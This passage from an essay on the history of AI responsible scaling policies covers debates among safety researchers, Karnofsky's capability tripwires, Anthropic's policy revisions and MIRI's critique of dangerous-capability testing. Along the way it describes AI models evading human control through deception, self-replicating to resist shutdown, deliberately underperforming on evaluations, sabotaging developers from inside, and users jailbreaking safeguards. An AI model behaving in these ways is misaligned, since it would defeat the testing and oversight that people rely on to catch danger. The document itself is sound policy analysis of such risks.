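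He acknowledged that a global, lasting and well-enforced pause on AI development and the production of some computing hardware would reduce the risk further than RSPs. He thought such a pause would be costly and was unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger, so he did not want it to be the only option. He was less sure about pausing large training runs in the West alone, because development might move to countries with laxer rules, and chips would keep piling up, which could make progress faster once the pause ended. One critic replied that the research group AI Impacts had looked for historical examples of this kind of catch-up and found none, and that less scaling would also mean less investment in chips.

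Christiano thought it well over 90% likely that Anthropic's level 3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe. He still called the tests "extremely rough and preliminary". Anthropic could change its policy by publishing the change and getting its board's approval, and he wanted independent oversight of such changes.

Barnes agreed with almost all of this but was more cautious about the models of the day. She estimated a chance of perhaps one in 1,000 that better tools and fine-tuning could overcome the key limitations of existing AI agents. She thought a single company could defend continuing at those odds, but that the world as a whole should not be doing so. If she ran the world, she would not have allowed anyone to scale up current systems or release their weights.

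### The dispute over a tenfold reduction

Christiano's boldest claim was that a very good RSP, implemented effectively, could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. He did not think this would make scaling safe. He wrote that people could reasonably complain that a private company causing a 1% risk of extinction was not "responsible", and that a more pessimistic person might expect a risk above 10% even after every developer adopted a very good policy.

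One commenter called the tenfold figure "wild". On this view, most of the uncertainty about AI comes from how hard alignment turns out to be. If it is easy, a pause adds little, and if it is extremely hard, a few more years will not solve it. A pause makes the difference only in the cases between, and the commenter thought those were fairly unlikely. As a comparison, the commenter forecast that even a strong international treaty would lower the risk of catastrophe only from about 60% to about 50%. (The commenter withdrew that forecast in March 2026.)

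Christiano replied that his tenfold figure assumed international coordination, not just a few companies keeping their promises. It also assumed export controls on countries that refused to join, and a much longer pause if alignment proved extremely difficult. He thought the difference between a low-effort and a high-effort attempt at the problem was about a factor of 1,000, which was large enough to matter. He saw perhaps a 50% chance of holding off AI development for many years if there was good evidence of danger. He argued that testers needed standards that identified more than 90% of unsafe systems, not standards that classified every system correctly.

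A simple calculation, which neither of them gave, helps show where they disagree. If a policy prevents a catastrophe only when the tests flag the danger in time and the response to the warning works, the share of the risk that remains is 1 minus the product of the probabilities of those two events.

| Tests flag the danger in time | The response works | Risk remaining | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
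| 90% | 100% | 10% | 10-fold |
| 90% | 90% | 19% | about 5-fold |
| 90% | 50% | 55% | 1.8-fold |
| 90% | 22% | 80% | 1.25-fold |

Even with tests as good as Christiano hoped for, the tenfold figure holds only if the response to their warnings almost never fails. He seems to have agreed, since he wrote that almost all the risk came from people failing to manage dangers they had already detected. The figure applies to a world where governments act on the warnings, so it is weak evidence about what the policies of autumn 2023 would achieve.

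Another participant defended large effects by pointing to other fields. This person cited figures showing that workers in the Netherlands die in accidents at about a seventeenth of the American rate, though strict rules may not be the whole reason. The skeptic accepted part of the point and raised their estimate of the reduction from about 1.15-fold to about 1.25-fold, still far below tenfold.

The tenfold figure also did not cover some dangers. A commenter reminded Christiano that he had earlier put a 15% probability on humanity ruining its future in some other way during a period of rapid change, such as through a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments. Christiano agreed that an RSP would not address those risks and doubted that many AI policies would.

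Others worried about dangers that nobody had thought of. One commenter argued that passing every test for known problems would not show that a system was safe, so developers should have to prove that it was. Russell had asked the Senate for something similar in July. Christiano agreed that unknown dangers were a valid concern, but replied that critics could not shift the burden of proof "by fiat" and would first have to persuade governments and companies. He himself would have set a lower threshold than Anthropic's, or required stricter protections for any system bigger than LLaMA, which Meta had released that February.

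### Why self-replication made a poor public example

On the same October day, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called for governments to prepare for far more capable AI. Russell was a co-author. Barnes praised the paper in her comment on Christiano's post. Someone replied that they agreed with most of it but were "a tiny bit nervous" about the way it and other publications used autonomous replication as an example of a dangerous ability.

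Christiano apparently wrote the reply. Its writer had advocated self-replication as a benchmark and suspected that ARC had helped make it so prominent, which fits Christiano better than anyone else in the discussion. The writer thought the benchmark worked well because copying itself is probably easier for an AI than almost anything catastrophic, such as designing superhuman weapons or organizing a coup, so a test for it should give an early warning. But the writer expected most people to find self-replication improbable as a catastrophe and "a bit science-fiction-y", whereas cyberattacks sound much more grounded, even though they don't threaten human survival by themselves either. The writer concluded that self-replication might be a good thing to test for but a bad first item on a public list, and deferred to people who understood politics better.

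Barnes had likewise written that her team's tests set a threshold well below existential risk. The team assumed that no one would resist the model, that it had its own weights, and that it could buy as many chips as it could afford. A model that passed might still be far from able to survive if people were trying to shut it down.

The distinction between self-replication as a benchmark and as a threat proved hard to keep. In the discussion of *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (2024), one participant reported that Christiano regretted how many people had come to treat self-replication as a threat in its own right. The participant thought a rogue model would spend its time evading removal, with far less computing power than the leading companies had. The post argues instead that a self-copying AI able to adapt and hide could become impossible to remove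 and would gradually lead to a loss of control.

The reply is useful evidence because it clearly separates two risk rankings. If Christiano wrote it, he was willing to put cyberattacks ahead of self-replication when speaking to the public, but still considered self-replication the better warning sign. Nothing in it suggests that he had come to fear hackers more than a takeover.

### Hubinger on measuring what policymakers notice

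Evan Hubinger, a former MIRI researcher who had moved to Anthropic and helped draft its responsible scaling policy (RSP), argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that it hardly mattered which dangerous ability companies measured, even to someone who cared only about human survival. He expected most such abilities to rise together as models improved, so testing any one of them should be enough. Companies could then concentrate on the abilities that policymakers noticed most. If the abilities did not rise together, testers would see that and could change course.

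This is probably the most direct argument of the period for using weapons tests to guard against loss of control. Its weakness is that two abilities can rise together and still become dangerous at different times. If a model can escape its developers a year before it can help a novice make a virus, the bioweapons test will give its warning a year too late. The protections also differ. Better security for the weights would help with both dangers, but training a model to refuse requests would help only against misuse.

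Hubinger expected that capability tests would eventually stop being enough. Like Shevlane and colleagues, he thought nobody yet knew how to test reliably whether a model would try to do harm. In his plan, companies would begin with capability tests, and the early safety work would mostly concern security and misuse. Governments would then turn the companies' policies into law. Before anyone built a model that might be capable of takeover, the law would require developers to understand its inner workings well enough to rule out hidden hostile aims. If researchers could not achieve this, scaling would stop.

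He therefore saw an RSP as a pause with a stated condition for ending it. He argued that anyone who wanted a pause presumably had such a condition in mind and should try to get it written into the policies. He sympathized with people who wanted a permanent stop but thought it unrealistic for now, because companies and governments give up possible future profits more readily than present ones. He also thought early successes create political influence instead of using it up, and cited research on American presidents, whose victories in Congress tend to lead to more.

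Commenters on the post doubted that the policies contained what Hubinger described. One wanted Anthropic to name specific tests, the scores at which it would stop, and the evidence that its safeguards would work. This commenter complained that, for models that might take over, the plan amounted to asking people to trust Anthropic to work something out later. Another pointed out that nobody had shown the promised understanding would arrive in time, and feared that when the moment came companies would reinterpret the rules and continue with the government's backing. Hubinger shared some of this worry. He wrote that the plan could fail at any step, and he wanted the policies to leave an explicit gap for the missing safety tests.

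### The critics who wanted a pause

Conjecture, an AI safety company headed by Connor Leahy, accused the people promoting responsible scaling policies (RSPs) of dishonesty. Its leaders wrote in October that many in the field believed all progress toward AGI should already have stopped, and that otherwise there was more than a 10% chance of everyone dying. According to Conjecture, these people did not say so publicly and misled everyone else by saying milder things. The company cited support for RSPs as the latest example.

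Several critics disliked the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" (RSP). In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, worried about people redefining terms in AI safety and traced many of his concerns to this phrase. He thought it implied that scaling could obviously be responsible and that an AI company would normally keep scaling. Another critic observed that people would expect more fishing if they heard of a "responsible fishing policy". Others went further and called RSPs "safety-washing", a way for companies to look careful without changing what they did.

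There was also a technical complaint. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) presents RSPs as a decent attempt at specific commitments that would probably do harm unless companies changed them. It recommends the ordinary risk management that other dangerous industries already use, which begins by estimating how likely each kind of disaster is and deciding how much risk is acceptable. This matters for misuse tests because a capability threshold can trigger without anyone having stated either number.

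Supporters changed their wording within days. ARC Evals had first presented responsible scaling policies as "one of the most promising paths forward" for avoiding a catastrophe, a phrase that still appears in *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*. On October 26 the team edited its post to clarify that it expected voluntary promises to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation. In a footnote, the team explained that readers had feared it would seem to prefer conditional pauses to an immediate one, even if the world could reliably achieve an immediate global pause.

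In *We're Not Ready*, published the next day, Karnofsky (2023) answered the question about a pause directly. He first disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He saw a more than 10% risk that AI would transform the world within a few years, and did not think adequate protections could be ready by then. If it were all up to him, the world would pause immediately, but he was less certain that a partial pause would help. He supported RSPs as a compromise with people who saw the risk differently.

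This largely met Conjecture's demand for candor and narrowed the dispute. Karnofsky and the pause advocates now agreed in public on what should happen in an ideal world, but they still disagreed about whether asking for less now would lead to more later. One critic asked Karnofsky to put his statement about pausing at the top of the ARC Evals post, so that officials would not mistake RSPs for what their supporters really wanted. The critic also objected to his calling the compromise "robustly" good when so many people had just rejected it. The financial interest Karnofsky disclosed is a reason for caution about his support for a policy that Anthropic had adopted, although his wish for a pause ran against that interest. In 2024 he made a fuller case for starting with chemical and biological weapons.

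### Soares's review of the company policies

Before its AI Safety Summit in November, the British government asked seven companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas, including responsible scaling, model evaluations and the prevention of misuse. On October 31, Soares reviewed the requests and most of the answers in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, with help from Matthew Gray. He thought that most of the requests were fine but that none of the answers came close to adequate.

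Soares rejected the idea that anyone could scale responsibly, because he thought any technical step toward smarter-than-human AI carried an unacceptable risk. He still welcomed companies writing down when they would pause, as a first step toward not advancing. But he wanted them to promise not to scale unless they had to, and to state in advance what would count as having to.

Soares thought evaluations were "at least harmless" and sometimes useful. He thought their main value was that they might help persuade people to stop, by making it obvious sooner that a shutdown was necessary, and that they might slow the race a little in the meantime. Christiano, by contrast, supported them because he wanted a company to be able to continue when its tests and protections were good enough.

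Soares was less enthusiastic about the measures aimed at misuse. He thought monitoring users seemed reasonable and "nice to have", but doubted that it did much against existential risks. Removing dangerous material from training data also seemed fine to him, though minor, and he did not expect it to matter for long. His one strong demand, which would also help against terrorists, was that companies must eventually stop releasing model weights to the public. He thought that at some point, possibly within a year and possibly not for decades, releasing the weights of the best models would effectively guarantee human extinction.

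Soares wanted governments to do other things first. They should limit the computing power companies could use, as well as set thresholds for capabilities, track AI chips, and halt the development of better ones. They should also set up a panel of independent actuaries to estimate how much risk each company was imposing on everyone else. He suggested that, in principle, companies would pay the people they endangered an insurance premium in proportion to that risk. Soares gave no prices, but by a rough calculation, at $10 million per life, close to the figure American regulators use, a 1% chance of killing eight billion people would cost $800 trillion. That is several times the world's annual output, so a premium at that level would amount to a ban.

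Finally, Soares wanted governments to have a plan ready before a test triggers. If the leading companies reported that they could not safely go on, and smaller groups were only slightly behind them, a pause by the leaders would gain very little time. Soares did not expect the problems that caused the pause to be easy to fix, and he had seen hardly anyone discuss what to do next. The exit clause in the ARC Evals proposal covered part of this case, but it allowed a company to keep scaling while it asked governments to intervene.

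He left alignment research done outside the companies off his list of priorities because he doubted that companies or regulators could tell whether such research was making progress. Hubinger's plan, by contrast, depended on their being able to tell.

The review ranked Anthropic's answer first, narrowly ahead of OpenAI's, and Meta's last, although Soares added that he would give every company an F. Misuse affected one placing. Soares had at first put Microsoft above Google DeepMind, but Gray pointed out that DeepMind had mentioned a system helping someone assemble a bioweapon, whereas Microsoft had not mentioned biological risks or catastrophes. This and Gray's other points persuaded Soares to move DeepMind up. Even Soares thus treated a company's willingness to talk about bioweapons as some evidence that it took the possibility of mass death seriously.

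Nothing in the review suggests that Soares had changed his ranking of the dangers. He accepted the tests because they cost little and might help bring about the halt he already wanted. In 2024, MIRI published a more technical critique of what such tests can show.

### The executive order and the Bletchley Declaration

The day before Soares's review, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. It applied to powerful general models that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, and gave three examples of such risks. The first two involved misuse, with a model making it substantially easier for non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or enabling powerful cyberattacks. The third was loss of control, with a model evading human control through deception.

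The order required companies training such models to report their plans, security measures and safety test results to the government. It did not require a company to stop if a result was bad. Until officials had written standards for the tests, companies had to report any results they had on help with bioweapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, and on the possibility of self-replication, among other subjects. The rules therefore still covered self-replication, which was ARC's benchmark.

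Biden's order also set thresholds for computing power, but only to determine who had to report. Soares and Yudkowsky had wanted governments to use such thresholds as ceilings. The interim threshold was 10²⁶ operations for most models and 10²³, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had considered an exception to his proposed ban only for biology. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

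On November 1, the first day of the summit at Bletchley Park, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, issued the Bletchley Declaration. They gave two dangers equal standing, warning of substantial risks from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They also accepted that serious, even catastrophic, harm could happen deliberately or by accident. However, they named cybersecurity and biotechnology as the fields that especially concerned them.

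Those fields are relevant to rogue AI as well as misuse, since an AI acting on its own might attack through either of them, as one does in Yudkowsky's own scenario. But they did match the expertise governments already had. The declaration set no capability thresholds and contained no plan for what governments would do if a test found a dangerous capability.

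## Karnofsky's case for starting with chemical and biological weapons, 2024

The Bletchley Declaration did not specify which test results should trigger action or what that action should be. Karnofsky proposed answers in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, published in September 2024 by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank where he was a visiting scholar. He summarized the idea behind responsible scaling policies as one rule. If a model has capability X, its developer must have protections Y in place, and must delay release or further development until it does. Companies can adopt such a rule voluntarily, and regulators could later enforce it. Karnofsky was writing for people new to the idea, so he spent most of the paper on one example, a model that can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction.

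### The weapons example

The novice in the example has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no relevant expertise. A human expert could probably coach such a person remotely through messages, photographs and video. Few people have that expertise, and fewer still want to use it to kill. A model that could replace the expert would make this coaching available to anyone with access to the model.

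Karnofsky called the triggering ability a "tripwire". A model reaches it when its advice would give a novice a substantial chance (for instance, more than 10%) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He did not define "catastrophic", but offered Covid-19, with an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as a reference point.

The 10% figure limits how useful a model's advice may be, but total harm also depends on how many people try. A model that gave each novice a 5% chance of success would stay below the tripwire. If 20 novices tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would still be 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

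If a model reaches the tripwire, the developer may release it only in a form from which a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. Both were difficult in 2024. Users could "jailbreak" the leading models, using certain patterns of dialogue to get them to break their own rules and help with nearly anything.

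A developer that cannot provide these protections should not release the model or even store it. In practice, it has to stop earlier, when tests show the tripwire is near, or it will already have a model it is not supposed to keep. Karnofsky also kept the exit clause from METR's 2023 proposal, which applies if a competitor that ignores such commitments is close to building more capable models.

### How to test for the tripwire

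In the ideal experiment, researchers would tell novices to make and release a real weapon, give some of them the model, and see how many succeeded. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky described three alternatives. Researchers could have volunteers carry out the hardest steps in a laboratory with a harmless substitute, such as a pathogen that does not spread between people. They could also have a human expert play the part of a future model and advise volunteers over Slack, to learn which steps are hardest and whether remote advice helps at all. The third alternative, which was much cheaper and which most testers used in 2024, was to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology.

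A model that fails the cheap question-and-answer tests is probably a poor weapons adviser, but one that passes may still be unable to coach anyone through the work. Laboratory trials provide better evidence, and a 10% tripwire makes them cheaper than the uplift trials described earlier. If 29 novices attempted the task with the model's help and all failed, researchers could be 95% confident that the true success rate was below 10%. But the result would apply only to the substitute task and the model tested.

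### What Karnofsky left out about loss of control

Karnofsky said little about why he started with chemical and biological weapons. He called the risk "commonly discussed" and wanted a relatively clear example, free of the commercial and legal concerns that shape company policies. A footnote lists official statements of concern, including Biden's executive order and the Bletchley Declaration.

Loss of control barely appears in the Carnegie Endowment paper. A footnote quotes the order's phrase about models evading human control, and Karnofsky mentions elsewhere that company policies also cover models that carry out dangerous tasks autonomously. He warns that the dangers getting attention might not prove to be the most important ones, and he does not rank weapons above loss of control in probability or severity anywhere in the paper.

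Karnofsky's next paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (December 2024), gave loss of control more space. He proposed six tripwires, which he grouped by subject and did not rank.

| Tripwire | What the model could do | Karnofsky's view of the possible damage |
|---|---|---|
| Basic chemical and biological weapons | Advise a novice as well as a human expert could | Trillions of dollars or more |
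| Advanced chemical and biological weapons | Raise a moderately funded state program to the level of a top expert team | Possibly much worse than a natural pandemic |
| Persuasion | Change far more votes or opinions per dollar | Hard to quantify |
| General cyber operations | Raise a moderately funded state program to the level of the best intelligence services | Hard to estimate; a weaker case than some others |
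| Software vulnerabilities | Find or exploit valuable new flaws much faster | Perhaps tens of billions of dollars a year; also a weaker case |
| Automated AI research | Do the work of a top company's research teams at similar cost, or greatly speed up AI progress | Speculative and disputed, with stakes that some people put as high as extinction |

Karnofsky wanted a tripwire to meet five criteria. It should correspond to a plausible threat. Protections against that threat should be hard enough to build that companies need to prepare in advance. Without them, there should be a real possibility of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. The tripwire's description should be precise enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could run within about a year. Finally, the AI ability it describes should be one that might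 emerge fairly soon.

Advice on chemical and biological weapons meets these criteria well partly because they favor dangers that are near and testable. Severity counts only up to a threshold, which a $100 billion disaster and human extinction both meet. Someone who thought AI takeover was by far the worst outcome could apply these criteria and still start with weapons.

Karnofsky tied the risk of losing control of AI to automated AI research. If a model could replace the few hundred top researchers at a leading company, running many copies might add the equivalent of hundreds of thousands more. He feared methods would then change so fast that models might develop dangerous goals before anyone noticed. He wanted companies to have a plan by then for preventing and detecting this, ideally one that most alignment researchers supported, but he admitted the science was young.

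Self-replication, the ability that Barnes's team had made prominent, is not among the six. Two months earlier, Anthropic had decided that self-replication at the levels it first considered did not call for level 3 protections, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Reaching those levels would now prompt more testing and faster work on stronger protections, but would no longer trigger the protections automatically. The October 2024 revision also added a threshold for automated AI research, which largely replaced self-replication as the warning sign for dangers beyond misuse.

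### The foothold argument

Karnofsky's 2024 papers contain most of an argument that he never set out in one place. The argument is that governments find it easiest to start with a harm that is already illegal and widely feared, because nobody has to settle what goals a future AI might have. Governments can also run concrete tests of whether a model helps someone make chemical or biological weapons. Once they have auditors, security standards and the legal power to hold back a model, they can use them against loss of control too.

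Treaties and national laws ban biological and chemical weapons, but they mainly concern people who make or use them. They don't specify how much a company must spend to stop its customers from trying. Fear of these weapons has also led to less regulation than Karnofsky's argument requires. He had thought that regulators might be able to write if-then rules into law within about two years. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) credited policies like its own with informing laws in California, New York and the European Union. Those laws make companies publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, but they don't provide a basis for a rule that would stop a dangerous model. Anthropic also wrote that safety had yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level in the United States.

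American officials later became more receptive because of a different danger, AI's ability to find software flaws. Anthropic had withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at this. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that many policymakers were now more open to acting, and that biological risks and then serious risks from autonomous AI might follow. He runs Anthropic, so he is not a neutral observer. On his account, though, a cyber capability that already existed did more to persuade officials than a weapons threshold that models might someday cross, although Karnofsky had considered the case for cyber tripwires weaker.

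Karnofsky's claim that the test is concrete has held up worst, because the harm in his example is easy to picture but the risk has been hard to measure. Anthropic activated its level 3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the weapons risk was low. Nine months later, it could not show that the risk was high either. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, and a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Karnofsky concluded that he had been wrong to imagine a single "risk line" that a company would visibly cross.

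Whether the machinery can be reused depends on the part. Blocking weapons questions does nothing about a model that acts without being asked. Security for the weights looked the most reusable, since METR's 2023 examples required it for both weapons help and self-replication. But Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, arguing that theft of the weights wasn't central to either of the threats it then had in mind. It thought the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and the threat from automated research came mainly from a model sabotaging the company from inside.

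Work on weapons safeguards has carried over more easily to other kinds of misuse. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that by October 2026 the company had built an automated system that searches for ways around its biological weapons filters. Anthropic had set that goal partly to keep ahead of state-backed attackers. The system could probably be adapted to other forbidden subjects, but it would not show whether a model was secretly working against its developer.

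The clearest carry-over is organizational. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that blocking weapons advice took cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and that Anthropic would not have managed it without something like its policy. He was unsure whether the result justified all the effort. He added that helping novices with weapons was not in the "maximal-stakes category" that he expected his readers to care about most, but that the company had built "muscles" it could use again to defend against misuse. For extreme risks more generally, he claimed only that such a policy can get a company to do difficult things.

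### Whom the tests alarm

The foothold argument also assumes that tests aimed more directly at takeover would persuade fewer people. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, made that claim two months before Karnofsky's first Carnegie paper. In *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, Ngo (2024) wrote that tests for hacking and deception address widespread concerns, whereas tests for automated AI research address a concern held only by people who already believe in existential risk from AI. He added that even those people do not think automated research is necessary for a catastrophe.

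Daniel Eth, an AI policy researcher, disagreed in a comment on the post. He thought that most people who dismiss the risk do so because it sounds like science fiction, and that it would sound much less so once AI was automating AI research. He also thought that people who tend not to consider ideas in isolation mostly struggle to separate the question of whether AI can do this research from the question of whether that would be dangerous. He pointed to a CBS host's interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as an example of how an ordinary person might react.

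Karnofsky had to include weapons on his list to win over anyone new, if Ngo was right. But if Eth was right, seeing AI automate research could be enough to convince people, though perhaps only once it was well under way, which would leave little time to respond.

The weapons tripwire does less well on Ngo's other criteria. He preferred tests that measure improvement over a wide range, because a test built around a single threshold matters only briefly, around the time a model reaches it. He also expected model releases, demonstrations and near-disasters to drive action better than tests do, and the response to Mythos Preview fits that expectation. Eth agreed that demonstrations might be more useful than tests.

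In June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* treated this as a serious danger and described systems that people might be unable to understand or monitor. This gives Eth some support, since the council is a mainstream foreign policy institute. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, skeptics suspected a business strategy, and the computer scientist Mark Riedl complained that the big companies were all joining a "hype train". Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public days before the warning. The critics were reacting to a company's announcement, so they may have distrusted the company more than the evidence.

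### Karnofsky at Anthropic

Karnofsky began advising Anthropic on its scaling policy about a year after the company adopted it, and joined full-time in January 2025 with the policy as his main job. Within a month he was pushing for a fundamental rewrite. Anthropic keeps a public log of the revisions, the most important of which are these:

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Weapons help or early signs of self-replication trigger level 3 protections; Anthropic pauses if they are not ready |
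| 2.0, October 2024 | Self-replication prompts more testing and faster preparation of protections, but no longer triggers level 3 by itself; automated AI research gets a threshold; a written case that a model is safely below the thresholds replaces tests fixed in advance |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Help for state weapons programs gets a threshold |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
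| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic drops its general promise to pause on its own; it must publish safety goals and regular risk reports |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic redefines the automated research threshold; still the current version in December 2026 |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate protections. Version 3.0 split that commitment in two, with separate table columns for what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot promise to meet the industry standard alone.

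Helping novices make chemical or biological weapons remains on the list, and Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections against it. Misaligned AI systems have their own row. The remaining promises to delay apply only to models that cross the threshold for automated research, so the weapons tripwire, which could stop a company in Karnofsky's 2024 example, no longer does so automatically. Anthropic would hold back a model that crossed the research threshold if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, or if all competitors with such models had shown that theirs were safe and Anthropic had not yet matched them.

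Karnofsky took significant responsibility for the rewrite and gave several reasons for it. He said the old policy seemed to require protections at higher levels, such as keeping the weights safe from the best-funded governments, that were unachievable without a pause that might last years. He thought a company pausing alone would look alarmist and encourage its rivals, especially while it could not prove that its models were dangerous. He preferred ambitious but achievable goals, as when a runner aims for a personal record instead of a world record.

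He also thought the old policy distorted the tests. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop, and he felt an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He did not think the company had made unreasonable judgments. But any voluntary if-then commitment has this weakness, because the company that would suffer from a bad result also decides whether the result is bad. An outside regulator would have less reason to overlook a bad result, which is an argument for the binding rules that Karnofsky had hoped voluntary policies would lead to.

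He was disappointed that so little of that regulation had arrived, though he said this was not new and had not prompted the change. The company gave more weight to politics, and listed an anti-regulatory climate among the problems with its old policy.

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected if-then commitments to work through regulation, and had usually mentioned an exit clause. His 2024 paper supports both claims, but it states the basic rule, including the delay, with no exception, and the exit clause appears only near the end, so readers had some reason to expect a firmer commitment.

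The same critic thought the conditional approach had drawn perhaps 60% of the field's talent and funding away from more direct efforts, such as persuading governments to limit computing power. Others disputed the estimate. Karnofsky replied that he had seen almost no political support for slowing AI down immediately, so he thought the record was even worse for people who had wanted a pause in 2023. Another commenter, apparently Hubinger, agreed that the original plan had depended on companies' policies becoming law, which he now thought extremely unlikely.

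On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company by then faced growing criticism from the AI safety community, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. In an essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. But he wanted a law with speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, the danger that Karnofsky had put last on his list of tripwires in 2024.

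## MIRI's analysis of what the tests can show, 2024

A tripwire like Karnofsky's works only if tests can show whether a model has crossed it. In September 2024, the month his first Carnegie paper appeared, MIRI began publishing detailed reasons to doubt that they could. It started with a comment on draft US guidance, with Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of its technical governance team as the contacts. By early December the two had also written two short papers. They concluded that tests could establish something useful about misuse but much less about loss of control, which MIRI considered the greater danger.

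### The comment on the American draft

The US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had published its draft guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), that July. A footnote repeats the definition of these models in Biden's executive order, which includes models that evade human control. But the advice covers only deliberate misuse, such as weapons development, cyberattacks and sexual images of real people made without their consent.

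MIRI (2024) welcomed the draft as an important step, especially its advice on preventing model theft, and looked forward to similar guidance on accidents and misalignment. It also pointed out that these dangers are connected to misuse, because malicious people might use powerful models carelessly, for instance to speed up unsafe AI development.

MIRI's main complaint was that NIST's draft sounded too confident. NIST had warned that a simple benchmark may suggest a danger that more realistic tests do not confirm. MIRI replied that easy tests with poor elicitation can also miss an ability the model has. A model that fails to exploit one kind of software flaw may still exploit another, especially if an attacker gives it the right documentation. MIRI warned against "a false sense of security" and thought the uncertainty might be reason enough not to release a powerful model widely. Soares had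 called evaluations "at least harmless" a year earlier, but his colleagues now thought they could do harm by wrongly reassuring people.

NIST's draft let each company decide how much risk was acceptable. MIRI wanted outside experts to review those limits, and ideally to set them, and wanted the limits expressed as numbers. It suggested, for example, that a company promise not to deploy a model in any way that created more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing more than 1,000 people.

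That limit is looser than it sounds, because it applies to each deployment separately. If companies made 100 deployments that each independently carried exactly this risk, the chance of at least one such disaster would be about 9.5% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). The limit also treats 1,001 deaths the same as human extinction. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing eight billion people means eight million expected deaths, so MIRI would presumably want a much stricter limit for extinction.

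MIRI admitted that nobody had a good way to tell whether a company had crossed such a limit. For the most severe risks, it therefore wanted developers to have to make a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, and independent experts to assess it. It worried that companies would otherwise use weak arguments to claim they had stayed within their limits. If regulators accepted those arguments for misuse, companies might use them for misalignment too, where they would be even less valid.

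In the comment, MIRI also asked companies to commit to halting development or limiting deployment if tests produced specific results, and to record how well they had predicted their models' abilities. For powerful models, MIRI preferred releases that a company can reverse. A company can cut off access to a model it hosts, but it cannot recall published weights.

### The assumptions behind a reassuring result

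*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, November 2024) examined how developers conclude that a model is safe when it fails a test. A developer lists the ways a model could cause harm, designs safe tasks to stand in for dangerous ones, and tries to get the model to complete them. If the model fails, the developer infers that it probably lacks the dangerous ability and is safe to deploy.

Barnett and Thiergart listed ten assumptions behind this reasoning, three about existing models and seven about predicting future ones. Four of them show most clearly how misuse differs from misalignment:

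| Assumption | For misuse | For a model acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have thought of every route to harm | Perhaps justifiable, if they can find every route that attackers would find | Much harder, because the model may notice routes that people miss |
| A model that fails the stand-in task would also fail the dangerous one | Perhaps justifiable, if evaluators understand the threat as well as attackers do | No clear way to justify it, because the model may not need the skill that the task measures |
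| Evaluators have brought out enough of the model's ability | Perhaps justifiable, if they have better access to the model than attackers do | No clear way to justify it, because the model may underperform on purpose |
| Evaluators have foreseen the routes open to the next model | Perhaps justifiable one day, but not in 2024 | Not feasible |

Failure on a stand-in task is reassuring only if every way of doing the real task requires the skill being tested, and this assumption is easy to overlook. For example, evaluators who want to know whether a model could break into a company's network might test whether it can exploit a flaw in the company's software. A model that fails might still get in by persuading an employee to reveal a password.

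Barnett and Thiergart proposed that regulators make developers publish their assumptions and justify them to independent experts, and that development of high-risk systems stop unless the assumptions hold with very high probability. They described this as a practical way to make developers more open. But by their own account, nobody could rigorously justify several of the assumptions in 2024, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly would have had to stop work on the most advanced models. Russell's burden of proof had the same consequence in 2023, and MIRI already wanted such a halt for other reasons.

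### Lower bounds and the GPT-4 Turbo example

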